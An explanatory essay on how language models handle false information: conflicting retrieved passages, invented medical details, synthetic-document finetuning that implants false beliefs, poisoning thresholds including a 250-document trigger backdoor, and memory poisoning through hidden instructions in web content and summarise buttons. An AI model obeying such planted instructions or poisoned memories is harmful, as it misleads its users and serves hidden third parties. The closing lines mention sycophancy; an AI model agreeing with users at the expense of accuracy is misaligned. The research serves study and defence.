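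Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Erik Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of what a set of reports states can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true. This holds even when the reports are independent, each has some credibility, and other things are equal. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three statements. One set is more likely to be true if the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other if they are more reliable. So we can't tell which set to believe from how well the statements fit together unless we also know something about how reliable the sources are.

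Defenders of coherence have replies. Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the argument against BonJour, now thinks that it defined independence and lack of credibility badly, and has shown that agreement can make a claim more probable under other definitions. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche questions whether a result about witnesses also defeats coherence as a theory of justified belief. These disputes matter to philosophers who want to base knowledge on coherence, but they do not help someone who has found three matching web pages, because the pages may not be independent under any reasonable definition.

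That person can look beyond the content of the pages, however. The theorems do not rule out checking origin, date and incentive, and each can change a multiplier in the calculation. A page that names an inspection report or a witness gives the reader something to trace. Dates limit who could have copied whom, and several new websites that announce the same discovery in one week may well belong to one campaign. To judge incentive, a reader can ask whether the author would have published the page even if the claim were false. Stoner plainly would have, since he wanted to see if chatbots would call him champion, whereas a council has little reason to invent the closure of its own bridge.

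Chatbots could use the same information, but software often gives them only excerpts that may lack dates and authorship. Even when the context includes those details, a model may not weigh them correctly. Experiments on knowledge conflicts measure how much weight it gives them.

### Early experiments on conflicting evidence

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a model's weights and its context, or between documents within the context. Early experiments created such conflicts by replacing the answer in a true passage with another name. Models mostly ignored these edited passages and gave the answer from their weights, which suggested that they were hard to mislead.

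Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, showed that the crude editing was largely responsible. One edited passage named London as the capital of the United States but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.". The team instead had ChatGPT write entirely new passages supporting a wrong or merely different answer. One named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and described its royal palace and museums.

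They tested eight models on questions about people, places and works. Each model first answered from its weights and wrote a supporting passage. The team dropped the question if the model changed its answer on seeing its own passage again, so that the remaining answers were fairly stable. Then they showed the model passages for and against its answer, and measured

memorisation ratio = answers from the weights ÷ (answers from the weights + answers from the opposing passages)

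Some results were as follows:

| Passages shown | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for the model's answer, two against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Two for, two against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| Two for, one against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |
| Two for, none against | 99.8% | 99.8% | 96.0% |

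When all the evidence contradicted their own answers, the models nearly always gave those answers up. A single supporting passage made them much more resistant, and GPT-4 kept its answer about half the time even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Planted pages are therefore most dangerous when no accurate page accompanies them, as in a data void.

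The models also tended to side with the majority, even though a majority in this experiment was very weak evidence. ChatGPT had written the opposing passages on request, so two of them were no more independent than two of the fake accounts of Xarumei, and nothing in the context showed this. The order of the passages also affected the models' answers, although order is not evidence. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% of the time when it came second.

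Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used real web pages to find out which features of a passage lead a model to adopt its answer. They collected disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and paired passages that answered yes with passages that answered no. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the passage's answer. They then edited passages and measured how the win rate changed.

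Adding scientific references or a more objective tone either barely changed the win rate or lowered it, while adding a sentence at the top that stated the question raised it substantially. This fits the suspicion that the Medium story about Xarumei did well because it discussed the subjects users were asking about.

These five models are now old, and the setup explains part of the result. Wan and colleagues left out each page's address and date, which a careful reader would want, and told the models to use only the text provided. The experiment therefore shows that signs of reliability inside the prose had little effect on the models, but it did not test how they would have used information about the publisher.

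### Source labels and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied that question on 13 open-weight models in *Whose Facts Win?*. They invented 7,440 pairs of conflicting records about fictional entities such as people, buildings and events. The records in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were plausible. They presented the records as plain tables to remove differences of style, and showed each pair in both orders.

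To isolate the effect of a source label, they compared the probability that the model gave to an answer with and without labels:

source preference = P(answer A | labelled records) − P(answer A | unlabelled records)

If labelling record A as from a newspaper and record B as from a social media user raises the probability a model gives answer A from 50% to 65%, the model's preference for the newspaper is 0.15. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, with government first in the overall ranking. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

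So models respond to the kind of source, at least when a label states it. But repeating the less credible source's information was enough to reverse the preference. The agencies in the test were also invented, and since a label is only text, a planted page can just as easily claim to come from a public body.

A careful reader with no grounds for choosing between two plausible records would decline to answer. When Schuster and colleagues offered the option "Can't be answered", most models assigned it a probability below 50%. The probability was 0.2% for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and 59.4% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

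An earlier study, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), also found that models respond unevenly to reliability. They generally expressed more confidence when the evidence was stronger. But when the researchers varied the credibility of a source, the probabilities GPT-4o gave its answers did not accurately follow the strength of the evidence.

Metales and colleagues ran the test closest to the calculation at the start of this section, varying the number of copies while keeping the claim fixed. They asked four models to judge claims about invented people, so the models couldn't have learned anything relevant in training. Each model saw a claim either alone or with reports from made-up news outlets, and answered true or false. The percentages below are the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

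| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten identical, from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
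| Three identical, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The two small models, Llama and phi4, usually rejected a claim after one report but usually accepted it when given two extra copies. Gemini Flash accepted almost anything after a single report, so repetition could make little difference. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, but the model accepted every claim that came in three different wordings.

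A paraphrased copy may thus persuade a more capable model better than a verbatim one. Treating different wording as a sign of separate sources is reasonable, since separate reporters do choose different words, but it becomes a weakness when anyone can have a chatbot produce the variants. A note that the three versions were rewrites of one story cut Gemini Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%, but had no such effect on the other models.

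Acceptance depended on more than the number of reports in every model. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, though part of phi4's drop occurred because some of its answers to the longest prompts ran past the length limit. Repetition had no effect on Llama when all the copies came from one outlet, so it seems to have responded to the variety of names. When the three identical reports came from Reuters, AP and BBC News instead of invented outlets, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini Pro. It returned to 95% or more for both when the reports were worded differently.

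Gemini Pro overcorrected when given the one-source note. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than the report alone, so the note should have lowered acceptance to the 64% that one report produced. Instead, acceptance fell to zero, which counted as a perfect score. The forced choice between true and false exaggerates the difference. When Gemini Pro could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of claims with one report and for all claims with three copies and the note.

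Warnings can also weaken honest evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares models' answers with an exact mathematical answer and finds that an instruction about copies can make a model discount sources that are not copies. It cites another test in which statements about sources reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. Even the larger reduction is small and would lower a probability of 50% to about 47%. The paper also reports that in earlier tests of repeated evidence, whether models overcounted depended on the model and the setting.

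### False details in medical text

The claims in those experiments were about people who don't exist. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) used falsehoods about medicine, a subject that models know a great deal about. They wrote 300 short cases, checked by doctors, that each contained one invented laboratory test, sign or condition. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives the examples "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign".

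The team gave the cases to six models and counted a failure when a model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what the test result meant. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt that warned about possible errors cut the average failure rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely words, made no significant difference, so random word choice was not the cause.

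These rates do not estimate how often doctors receive such answers. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of similar studies, classes the test as unlike real use because the researchers misrepresented facts on purpose. A doctor is unlikely to invent a blood test but might mistype the name of a real one or paste in a record that contains someone else's mistake.

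A larger study by Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, used that kind of record. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that the team tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing false medical information. The University of Nebraska Medical Center gives the same figures and describes the material as hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts, but it may describe only part of the study.

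For the discharge notes, the team took real hospital summaries and inserted one false recommendation into each. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives the example of a note in which a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet was advised to "drink cold milk". Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that errors in realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media conversations. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, told HealthExec that "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written".

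That conclusion goes slightly further than the comparison supports. A false recommendation in a discharge note and a health myth from social media differ in content as well as style, and the common myths were probably in the models' training data, along with their refutations. To separate the effects of content and style, researchers would need to put the same false sentence into both kinds of text.

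The team also presented claims both neutrally and with fallacious arguments, such as an appeal to authority. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that models generally detected false claims better when the fallacy was explicit, though results varied between models and datasets. A bad argument is apparently a sign that the claim is false, and a plain sentence in a routine document lacks that sign. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions, so size alone does not solve the problem.

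### Why models accept what they read

These results have three likely explanations. A model may be unable to detect the falsehood. It may be able to detect it but do so only when asked. Or training may have taught it to rely on its context. All three can be true, but they make different predictions.

Models do much better when they know the subject, as we would expect if inability were the main cause. When Metales and colleagues gave phi4 three identical reports, it accepted 90% of the lies about invented people but only 24% of the lies that contradicted facts known to a small reference model. For the invented people, true claims gained acceptance at nearly the same rate as false ones, because the models had only the reports to judge by. Invented medical terms may be hard to detect for a similar reason. A model's weights contain no list of all laboratory tests, so nothing in them plainly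 contradicts a new name.

Inability cannot explain the results of Xie and colleagues, however. Their models had already given a different answer, and had kept to it in a second test, before they accepted two passages that contradicted it. Something in the models' weights conflicted with the passages, but the models followed the passages anyway.

If models can detect falsehoods but need prompting, a warning should help even if it adds no new facts. The warning in the 2025 medical test reduced failures by a third on average, and by more than half for GPT-4o. Similarly, Schuster and colleagues found that models usually showed a stronger preference between two sources when asked directly to compare their credibility than when using them to answer a question.

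Prompting is also only a partial explanation. After the warning, models still elaborated on the invented detail in 44% of cases, and the one-source note barely affected the two small models. The warning might also work by making a model suspicious of everything. Researchers could check this by adding real but rare tests to the same cases and counting how often a warned model rejects them.

The third explanation, that models learn to rely on their context, fits the jump in Gemini Flash's acceptance from about zero to 93% after one report, and models' tendency to abandon their own answers. Developers have good reason to train models this way, since retrieval would be useless if a model ignored new information that differed from its weights. But Xie and colleagues, like Wan and colleagues, instructed models to answer from the supplied text, so models that adopted a false claim were partly following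 instructions.

The best evidence that training matters is that Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% by training models further to resist it, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. This shows that training can change how much weight models give a repeated claim, but not which part of ordinary training produced the weakness. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions, as Naboulsi did for invented references, would test this more directly.

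Whether the failure is avoidable seems to depend on the subject and the model. When the subject is obscure or invented, a model often has no way to recognise the falsehood and tends to rely on the context it is given. More of the failures look avoidable with familiar subjects and larger models, because the model has the relevant knowledge and a prompt can sometimes get it to use that knowledge. This evidence comes from models less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, which may respond better to signs of copying without being prompted.

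### When accepting the context is right

A model that did not rely on its context would be worse at most of its work. If a user pastes in a contract and asks for the notice period, the answer should come from the contract, even if most contracts have a different one. Questions about a novel, a company's internal rules or a patient's list of medicines should also be answered from the text provided. The model's weights contain nothing that could correct such details.

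Text in the context can also correct errors a model learned in training, and a model that always kept its first answer would keep those errors. Before seeing any passages, ChatGPT answered 44.4% of one set of questions from Xie and colleagues incorrectly. In one example it named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage written to contradict that answer happened to name the right one, Otto Preminger.

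A true report of a recent change contradicts what a model learned in training, just as a lie does. Metales and colleagues included true updates to known facts alongside the lies. With three identical reports, phi4 accepted 20% of the updates and 24% of the lies, while Gemini Flash accepted 39% of the updates and 31% of the lies. Making either model more sceptical of reports in general would probably have made it reject more true updates as well as more lies.

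How a model should use a claim also depends on the task. When a user asks for a summary of the discharge note, the model should report that it recommends cold milk, ideally with a warning that the advice looks wrong. It should not give that recommendation as medical advice to a user who asks how to treat the bleeding, even though the same note is in the context.

When a model searches the web, it can often report a claim without presenting it as true. It could state that one website names Stoner as the world champion, that Stoner owns the website, and that the Wikipedia paragraph cites that website. A reader could then see that the two sources have the same origin and take that into account when judging the claim.

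## What happens when false documents are part of the training data?

When a false document is in the training data, its claim can end up in the model's weights. The claim can then affect answers in any conversation, and the user has no page to inspect. A retrieved page or a pasted hospital note, by contrast, can mislead a model only while it is in the context. To study the effects of false training data, researchers train models on documents that treat a false claim as true.

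### How a claim gets into the weights

During training, a program goes through each document and measures how badly the model predicts its tokens:

loss = −[ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

A false training document might tell bakers to preheat the oven to 450 °F (232 °C) for a cake, when the usual temperature is about 350 °F (177 °C). If the model gives "450" a probability of 2% at that point, the token adds 3.9 to the loss, compared with 0.7 at a probability of 50%. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, so "450" becomes a little more likely next time. The same weights also help produce other sentences about ovens.

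When the claim comes from a page in the context, the model can name the page as its source, and its weights still contain what it learned about baking. After training on false documents, the model usually can't trace the claim to any of them, and the same changes to its weights that made it more likely to answer 450 degrees also made it less likely to answer 350.

Completing a sentence with "450" is weak evidence of belief, however, because a model that had learned only the phrase might still write a recipe with the oven at 350 °F.

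### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning tries to teach the claim together with its consequences. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined a version that researchers at Anthropic had described earlier that year. For the cake, it works as follows:

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true. In this world professional bakers preheat to 450 °F, use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla. The description gives reasons and consequences, because one changed fact raises questions about others. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, would a year still have the same length?
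2. A language model plans many types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It thinks of specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises each one to support the description more clearly.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train an existing chatbot model on the mixture.

The web pages help keep the model from bringing up cakes too often. Each false document also begins with a marker that the model sees but does not learn to produce. The model learns to bring up cakes after this marker, which never appears in normal use. Without these measures, trained models often mentioned cakes in conversations that had little to do with the subject.

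Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims. In most tests, they trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on each claim. They sorted the claims by how strongly each one conflicts with what the model had already learned.

| Class | Claims | Example | What the model had learned before |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing about the event |
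| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the real result |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Science that conflicts with the claim on inspection |
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes bake at 450 °F; gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that plainly contradicts it |

The classes are rough. The bottom row groups the false cake recipe with a claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places, although a wrong oven temperature contradicts only cookbooks. The list of events after the cutoff is also flawed. It includes the shootings of Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, which really happened, so the appendix may give the true version of some events by mistake.

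The probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question was a better predictor than the classes. For most tests, it accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims in how well the training worked. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted the outcome less well.

### Does the claim affect other answers?

Slocum and colleagues compared the finetuned models with two methods that need less compute. The first was prompting. They had Claude write 20 versions of an instruction designed to convince the model of the claim, and used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly, without any training on documents. It finds a layer that links a subject to a fact, here the ideal baking temperature to 350 °F, and changes the link to 450 °F.

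The tests of generality were tasks that depend on the claim but don't state it. For the cake claim, the model had to write software for a smart oven, describe the safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from guessed quantities. If the model treats 450 °F as normal, its estimate should assume that ovens wear out sooner.

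After either prompting or finetuning, the model used the claims in such answers, though egregious claims had a weaker effect in the practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one statement about a subject but not the model's other answers. In one example, the false claim was that traders unconsciously prefer prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence. When asked how much university courses in behavioural finance earn in tuition fees, the finetuned model cited the invented research as a reason for demand, while the edited model gave an ordinary estimate.

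The false documents were all in English, but the models also gave the same false answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, graded the answers, and Slocum and colleagues left out those it found ambiguous, so their rates cover only answers that clearly took a side. The comparison is even weaker for events after the cutoff. The model before finetuning already favoured many of the false versions, because the real events had been surprising. It also declined to answer half of the direct questions, while the finetuned models declined 20%.

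### Does the claim survive a challenge?

Prompting and finetuning had different effects when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but the false documents said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then gave the true result, while the finetuned one repeated the false result and margin.

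They also showed each model its own false answer, told it that another model with false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The prompted model found the error, but the finetuned one quibbled about whether an abortion ban was still blocked in court and again concluded that the amendment had passed.

When told to say what it actually believed, the prompted model could recover the true result, which was still in its weights. The same instruction led the finetuned model back to the false version, because finetuning had made it part of what the model believed. Most plausible false claims also survived a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions.

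Longer reasoning made almost no difference either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, on six of the claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript about the cake, it wrote that 350 °F is common advice, compared the two temperatures and chose 450 °F.

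Egregious claims held up less well under testing. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues put the full true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely, neither prompting nor finetuning produced much support for the egregious claims. One such claim, that cake should be baked at 450 °F, did persist in some tests.

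The finetuned models often abandoned the false claim when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, which worked much better than arguing with them. But a search that returned the false account moved models without the finetuning about as far toward the false claim. This fits the reliance on context seen in the experiments on conflicting evidence, and doesn't show that the models recognised which account was true. A chatbot with good search results may therefore give a correct answer even if its weights contain a planted claim.

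### Looking inside the model

A model could be acting as if a claim were true while representing it internally as false. To test for this, researchers use a probe, a simple formula that tries to read the difference from the model's internal activity:

P(statement is true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes while processing the statement. The researchers fit a and b on statements they already know to be true or false, then apply the formula to new ones. Slocum and colleagues fitted a probe on 200 true and false statements about general knowledge. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and its true counterpart as false.

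The test checked whether a model's internal activity on a claim resembled its response to a true statement. Claims taught by finetuning usually passed, except for the most egregious ones. Claims given in a prompt usually passed too, even though the models dropped them under pressure. The test alone therefore can't show whether a model will keep a claim under pressure.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 20 false and 20 true claims together. They looked for a single formula that could separate the false claims from true ones, including on subjects not used to fit it. The formula detected most of the false claims, but missed the finetuned claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

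The formula may detect a claim even if the model does not treat it as false. The false documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and part of the formula seemed to respond to how normal a statement sounded. The training documents included true claims to control for such cues, but this may not have removed all of them.

### What the documents need to contain

Models used a false claim in more contexts when the documents containing it were more varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different requests used to generate them. With a single request, the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these answered direct questions almost as the researchers intended, but used the claim much less in related tasks. Unlike rewordings of one paragraph, a set that includes oven manuals, recipes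 and bakery budgets trains the model to predict what follows from baking at 450 °F.

Agreement with the description and plain statements of the claim also mattered, while a realistic appearance mattered little. Llama classified many of the documents as machine-written before it was trained on them, and still learned from them. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them all, had no strong effect. Labels such as "newspaper" did matter in the experiments where models read conflicting records in their context. Perhaps a label helps a model choose between two records in its context but matters less when the task is to predict the next word.

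In some tests, the documents themselves began with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In others, the documents also listed which parts were false. Slocum and colleagues compared these documents with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true.

| Added to the training text | Effect on more plausible claims | Effect on egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
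| A short notice that the document is false | Little or none | Weaker belief |
| The notice and a list of the false parts | Little or none | Weaker belief |
| An instruction to pretend, at the top of a document | Weaker belief when the model compares both accounts | No belief |
| An instruction to pretend, in a training conversation | No belief | No belief |

The models could understand the notices, since they pointed to the warning and answered no when the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy. But training rewards predicting the text below the warning, and that text still contains the 450 °F figure. Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend works because the model learns the claim as part of a role and drops that role when the instruction is gone, but they did not test this explanation directly.

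The result is relevant to hoaxes that contain an open admission that they are fake, such as the bixonimania preprints. An admission that a human reader would find decisive might do little to stop a model from learning the claim, at least if enough documents repeat the claim. The result may not apply to news coverage that debunks a hoax, because such coverage contradicts the claim throughout, while the tests only added warnings to documents whose main text supported the claim.

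### Can a prompt produce the same belief?

Finetuning a new model for every claim is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would treat any claim placed in a labelled slot as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on false documents about thousands of different claims, with each document preceded by a slot that stated its claim. Then they put a new claim in the slot and asked the model questions that depended on it.

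They counted an answer as belief if it followed the claim and did not mention the prompt as a source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about new claims, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of claims thus added about ten percentage points. Adding documents about the same claims helped less. With 40 claims, going from one document per claim to 500 raised the rate from 21% to 32%. (The text of the paper gives 8% for one document, but its table shows that this is the original model's rate.)

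On Fermi estimates and questions about consequences, the model came close to models finetuned on a single claim, except for events after the cutoff. It was weaker when users pushed back. Further training that rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt improved several scores, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model may simply have learned to hide its source.

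They therefore also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into likely output words, and looked for words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false claim in the slot, and rarely after training. This supports the idea that the trained model does not internally represent the claim as false, but it is not conclusive. Training on thousands of documents that contain no doubt about the claim in the slot could also teach a model to stop producing words of doubt there.

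The method may not carry over to stronger models. Qwen3.6-27B followed new claims about 90% of the time, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases. The method also worked less well with new claims from two public datasets than with new claims from the generator that produced the training claims. On the public datasets, the smaller model's rate rose from about 16% to 60% as the number of training claims grew from 100 to 4,000.

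Training on many claims did have one advantage over finetuning on a single claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models finetuned on one claim became worse at telling them apart, while the model trained on many claims kept most of this ability. Training a model on one falsehood can evidently make it worse at judging what is real, even on subjects the documents don't cover.

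### A model trained on fictional studies

A transcript published by Anthropic shows how such training might look to an investigator who doesn't know about it. Claude had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had given hidden flaws, and it could question the model and search the model's training data. Claude reported more than 630 references to a fictional study, "Thompson et al. Oxford 2024", in a body of invented papers that cited one another. It also reported that the model continued to treat the studies as real even after being told they were fictional.

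That description comes from the auditing model, Claude, which was 95% confident that coordinated false documents had caused the model's odd behaviour, such as promoting bottled water and adding voting reminders to unrelated answers. Its main argument was that instructions could suppress all these habits, so the model must have learned them. But this would be true of habits learned in any way, so it doesn't show that the fictional studies caused them. The search results are better evidence because they concern text that was in the training data. They make this a plausible case of circular citation inside a training set, where hundreds of references lead back to research that nobody did.

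### How much false text is enough?

Most claims needed fewer than the 40,000 documents used in the main experiments. Slocum and colleagues repeated the training with 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. False answers typically began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, belief in the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff was already high on direct questions. Belief in the egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

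Repetition could partly replace new text. When the researchers kept the amount of training the same but trained the model repeatedly on 2,000 documents, it believed the more plausible claims as much as before. But its belief in an egregious claim, that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code, fell from 80% to 50%.

These counts do not measure how many false web pages it would take to mislead a future model. In the experiments, false documents made up half of the text in a final stage of training. In the first, much larger stage, they would be mixed with everything else the developer had collected. Ten thousand documents of 500 tokens each would make up one token in two million in a run of 10 trillion, and the same run would include many recipes that give a temperature of 350 °F.

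Alber and colleagues (2025) came closer to that situation in a *Nature Medicine* study. They replaced part of a large pretraining collection with medical misinformation and found that replacing 0.001% of the tokens made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. If the effect depends on the share of false tokens, a training run of 10 trillion tokens would need 100 million false ones, or 200,000 documents of the length that Slocum and colleagues used. If it depends on the absolute number, a larger run would offer no extra protection.

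An October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute supports the second possibility, but for a different kind of effect. About 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, and the number hardly changed with model size. The models had to learn only one response, to a phrase that occurs almost nowhere else, so no other text competed with the planted documents. To believe that cakes bake at 450 °F, a model must give that answer to differently worded questions and use it in recipes, despite thousands of pages that contradict it. The 250 figure is therefore not an estimate of how many documents it takes to implant a belief.

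Claims about invented things, such as bixonimania or the Xarumei company, fall between these cases. They have no true version to displace, so they may need fewer documents than the false claims about cake. But a model would still have to recall the details and apply them to new questions, and none of these experiments measured how many documents that takes.

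## How can a chatbot seem to remember a false claim from an earlier session?

Suppose the resident from the earlier example reads the false page about the bridge on Monday and discusses it with a chatbot. On Thursday she opens a new session and asks which road to take while the bridge is closed. The chatbot suggests a detour and treats the closure as a fact. It seems to have remembered Monday's conversation, or even to have learned the claim for good. There are four possible explanations:

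- A memory feature saved a note about the closure on Monday and added it to Thursday's context.
- The chatbot searched the web again and found the same false page.
- The claim is in the model's weights.
- The resident's own question stated that the bridge was closed, and the model went along with it.

The model's weights are the least likely source of the false claim after only three days, because a conversation does not change them. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve later models unless the user turns that setting off. Even if the conversation were used this way, it would probably have little effect, since implanting a false claim in the finetuning experiments typically took thousands of documents.

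The other three causes are harder to tell apart, and they can combine. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot may use what it remembers about a user to write a better search query. A note about the bridge could therefore lead the search back to the false page, and the answer would depend on both the note and the page.

### What a memory feature adds to the context

A memory feature adds notes from earlier conversations to later sessions. Software creates these notes by picking out details that may be useful, usually with the help of a language model. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the risks of stored memories, describes how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do this. Hidden instructions that users have extracted from such products suggest that the products usually add a fixed set of notes at the start of every conversation. ChatGPT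 may pick out details after each message, while Claude may do so at the end of a session.

ChatGPT's memory at first used only "saved memories", a list of separate entries. OpenAI later added information from all of a user's past conversations. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also use custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The current version, "improved memory", keeps updating a broad summary of the user, though some users can switch back to the older list.

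The older list of saved memories makes a false claim easier to trace, because the user can read and delete each entry. The newer summary gives only an overview and may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. When an answer draws on personal information, a "Sources" list may appear below it and name the past chat or saved memory involved. But OpenAI warns that this list may not include everything that shaped the answer, so a claim may come from memory even if no source is shown. A saved memory may also remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

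Microsoft 365 Copilot lists its saved memories in the personalization settings, where users can delete single entries or turn the feature off. Users of either product can also ask the chatbot what it remembers. The reply is useful, but the model generates it like any other answer, so it can contain errors or omissions.

### Notes planted by someone else

A false note can come from a source the user never knowingly consulted. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that outside material, such as a document, an image or a web page, could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. According to a press report quoted in the comments under Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), ChatGPT recorded that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted the Earth was flat, and it used these details in later conversations.

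OpenAI at first closed Rehberger's report, classifying the flaw as a safety issue rather than a security one. A month later he submitted a more serious demonstration, in which the Mac version of ChatGPT sent a server he controlled everything the user and the chatbot wrote.

By early 2026, companies were trying to plant memories in AI assistants as a form of advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted or preferred source. The attempts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the businesses was a security vendor. The companies hid the instructions behind buttons for summarising a page, and ready-made software for adding such buttons was freely available.

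Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract based on a manipulated recommendation is imaginary. The attempts are still relevant to apparent memory, because a user who clicked such a button weeks ago would not recall telling the assistant anything about the company.

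A note that names a trusted source can also do harm even if it contains no false claim. If the note leads the assistant to prefer one company's pages in later searches, the assistant may retrieve a false claim from one of them, with a working link. Deleting that page from the results would remove the claim, but the assistant would still prefer the company's other pages.

### Notes that preserve a user's mistake

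People can also put false claims into a chatbot's memory by accident. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied whether a user's mistake in one conversation affects answers in the next. They were looking for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

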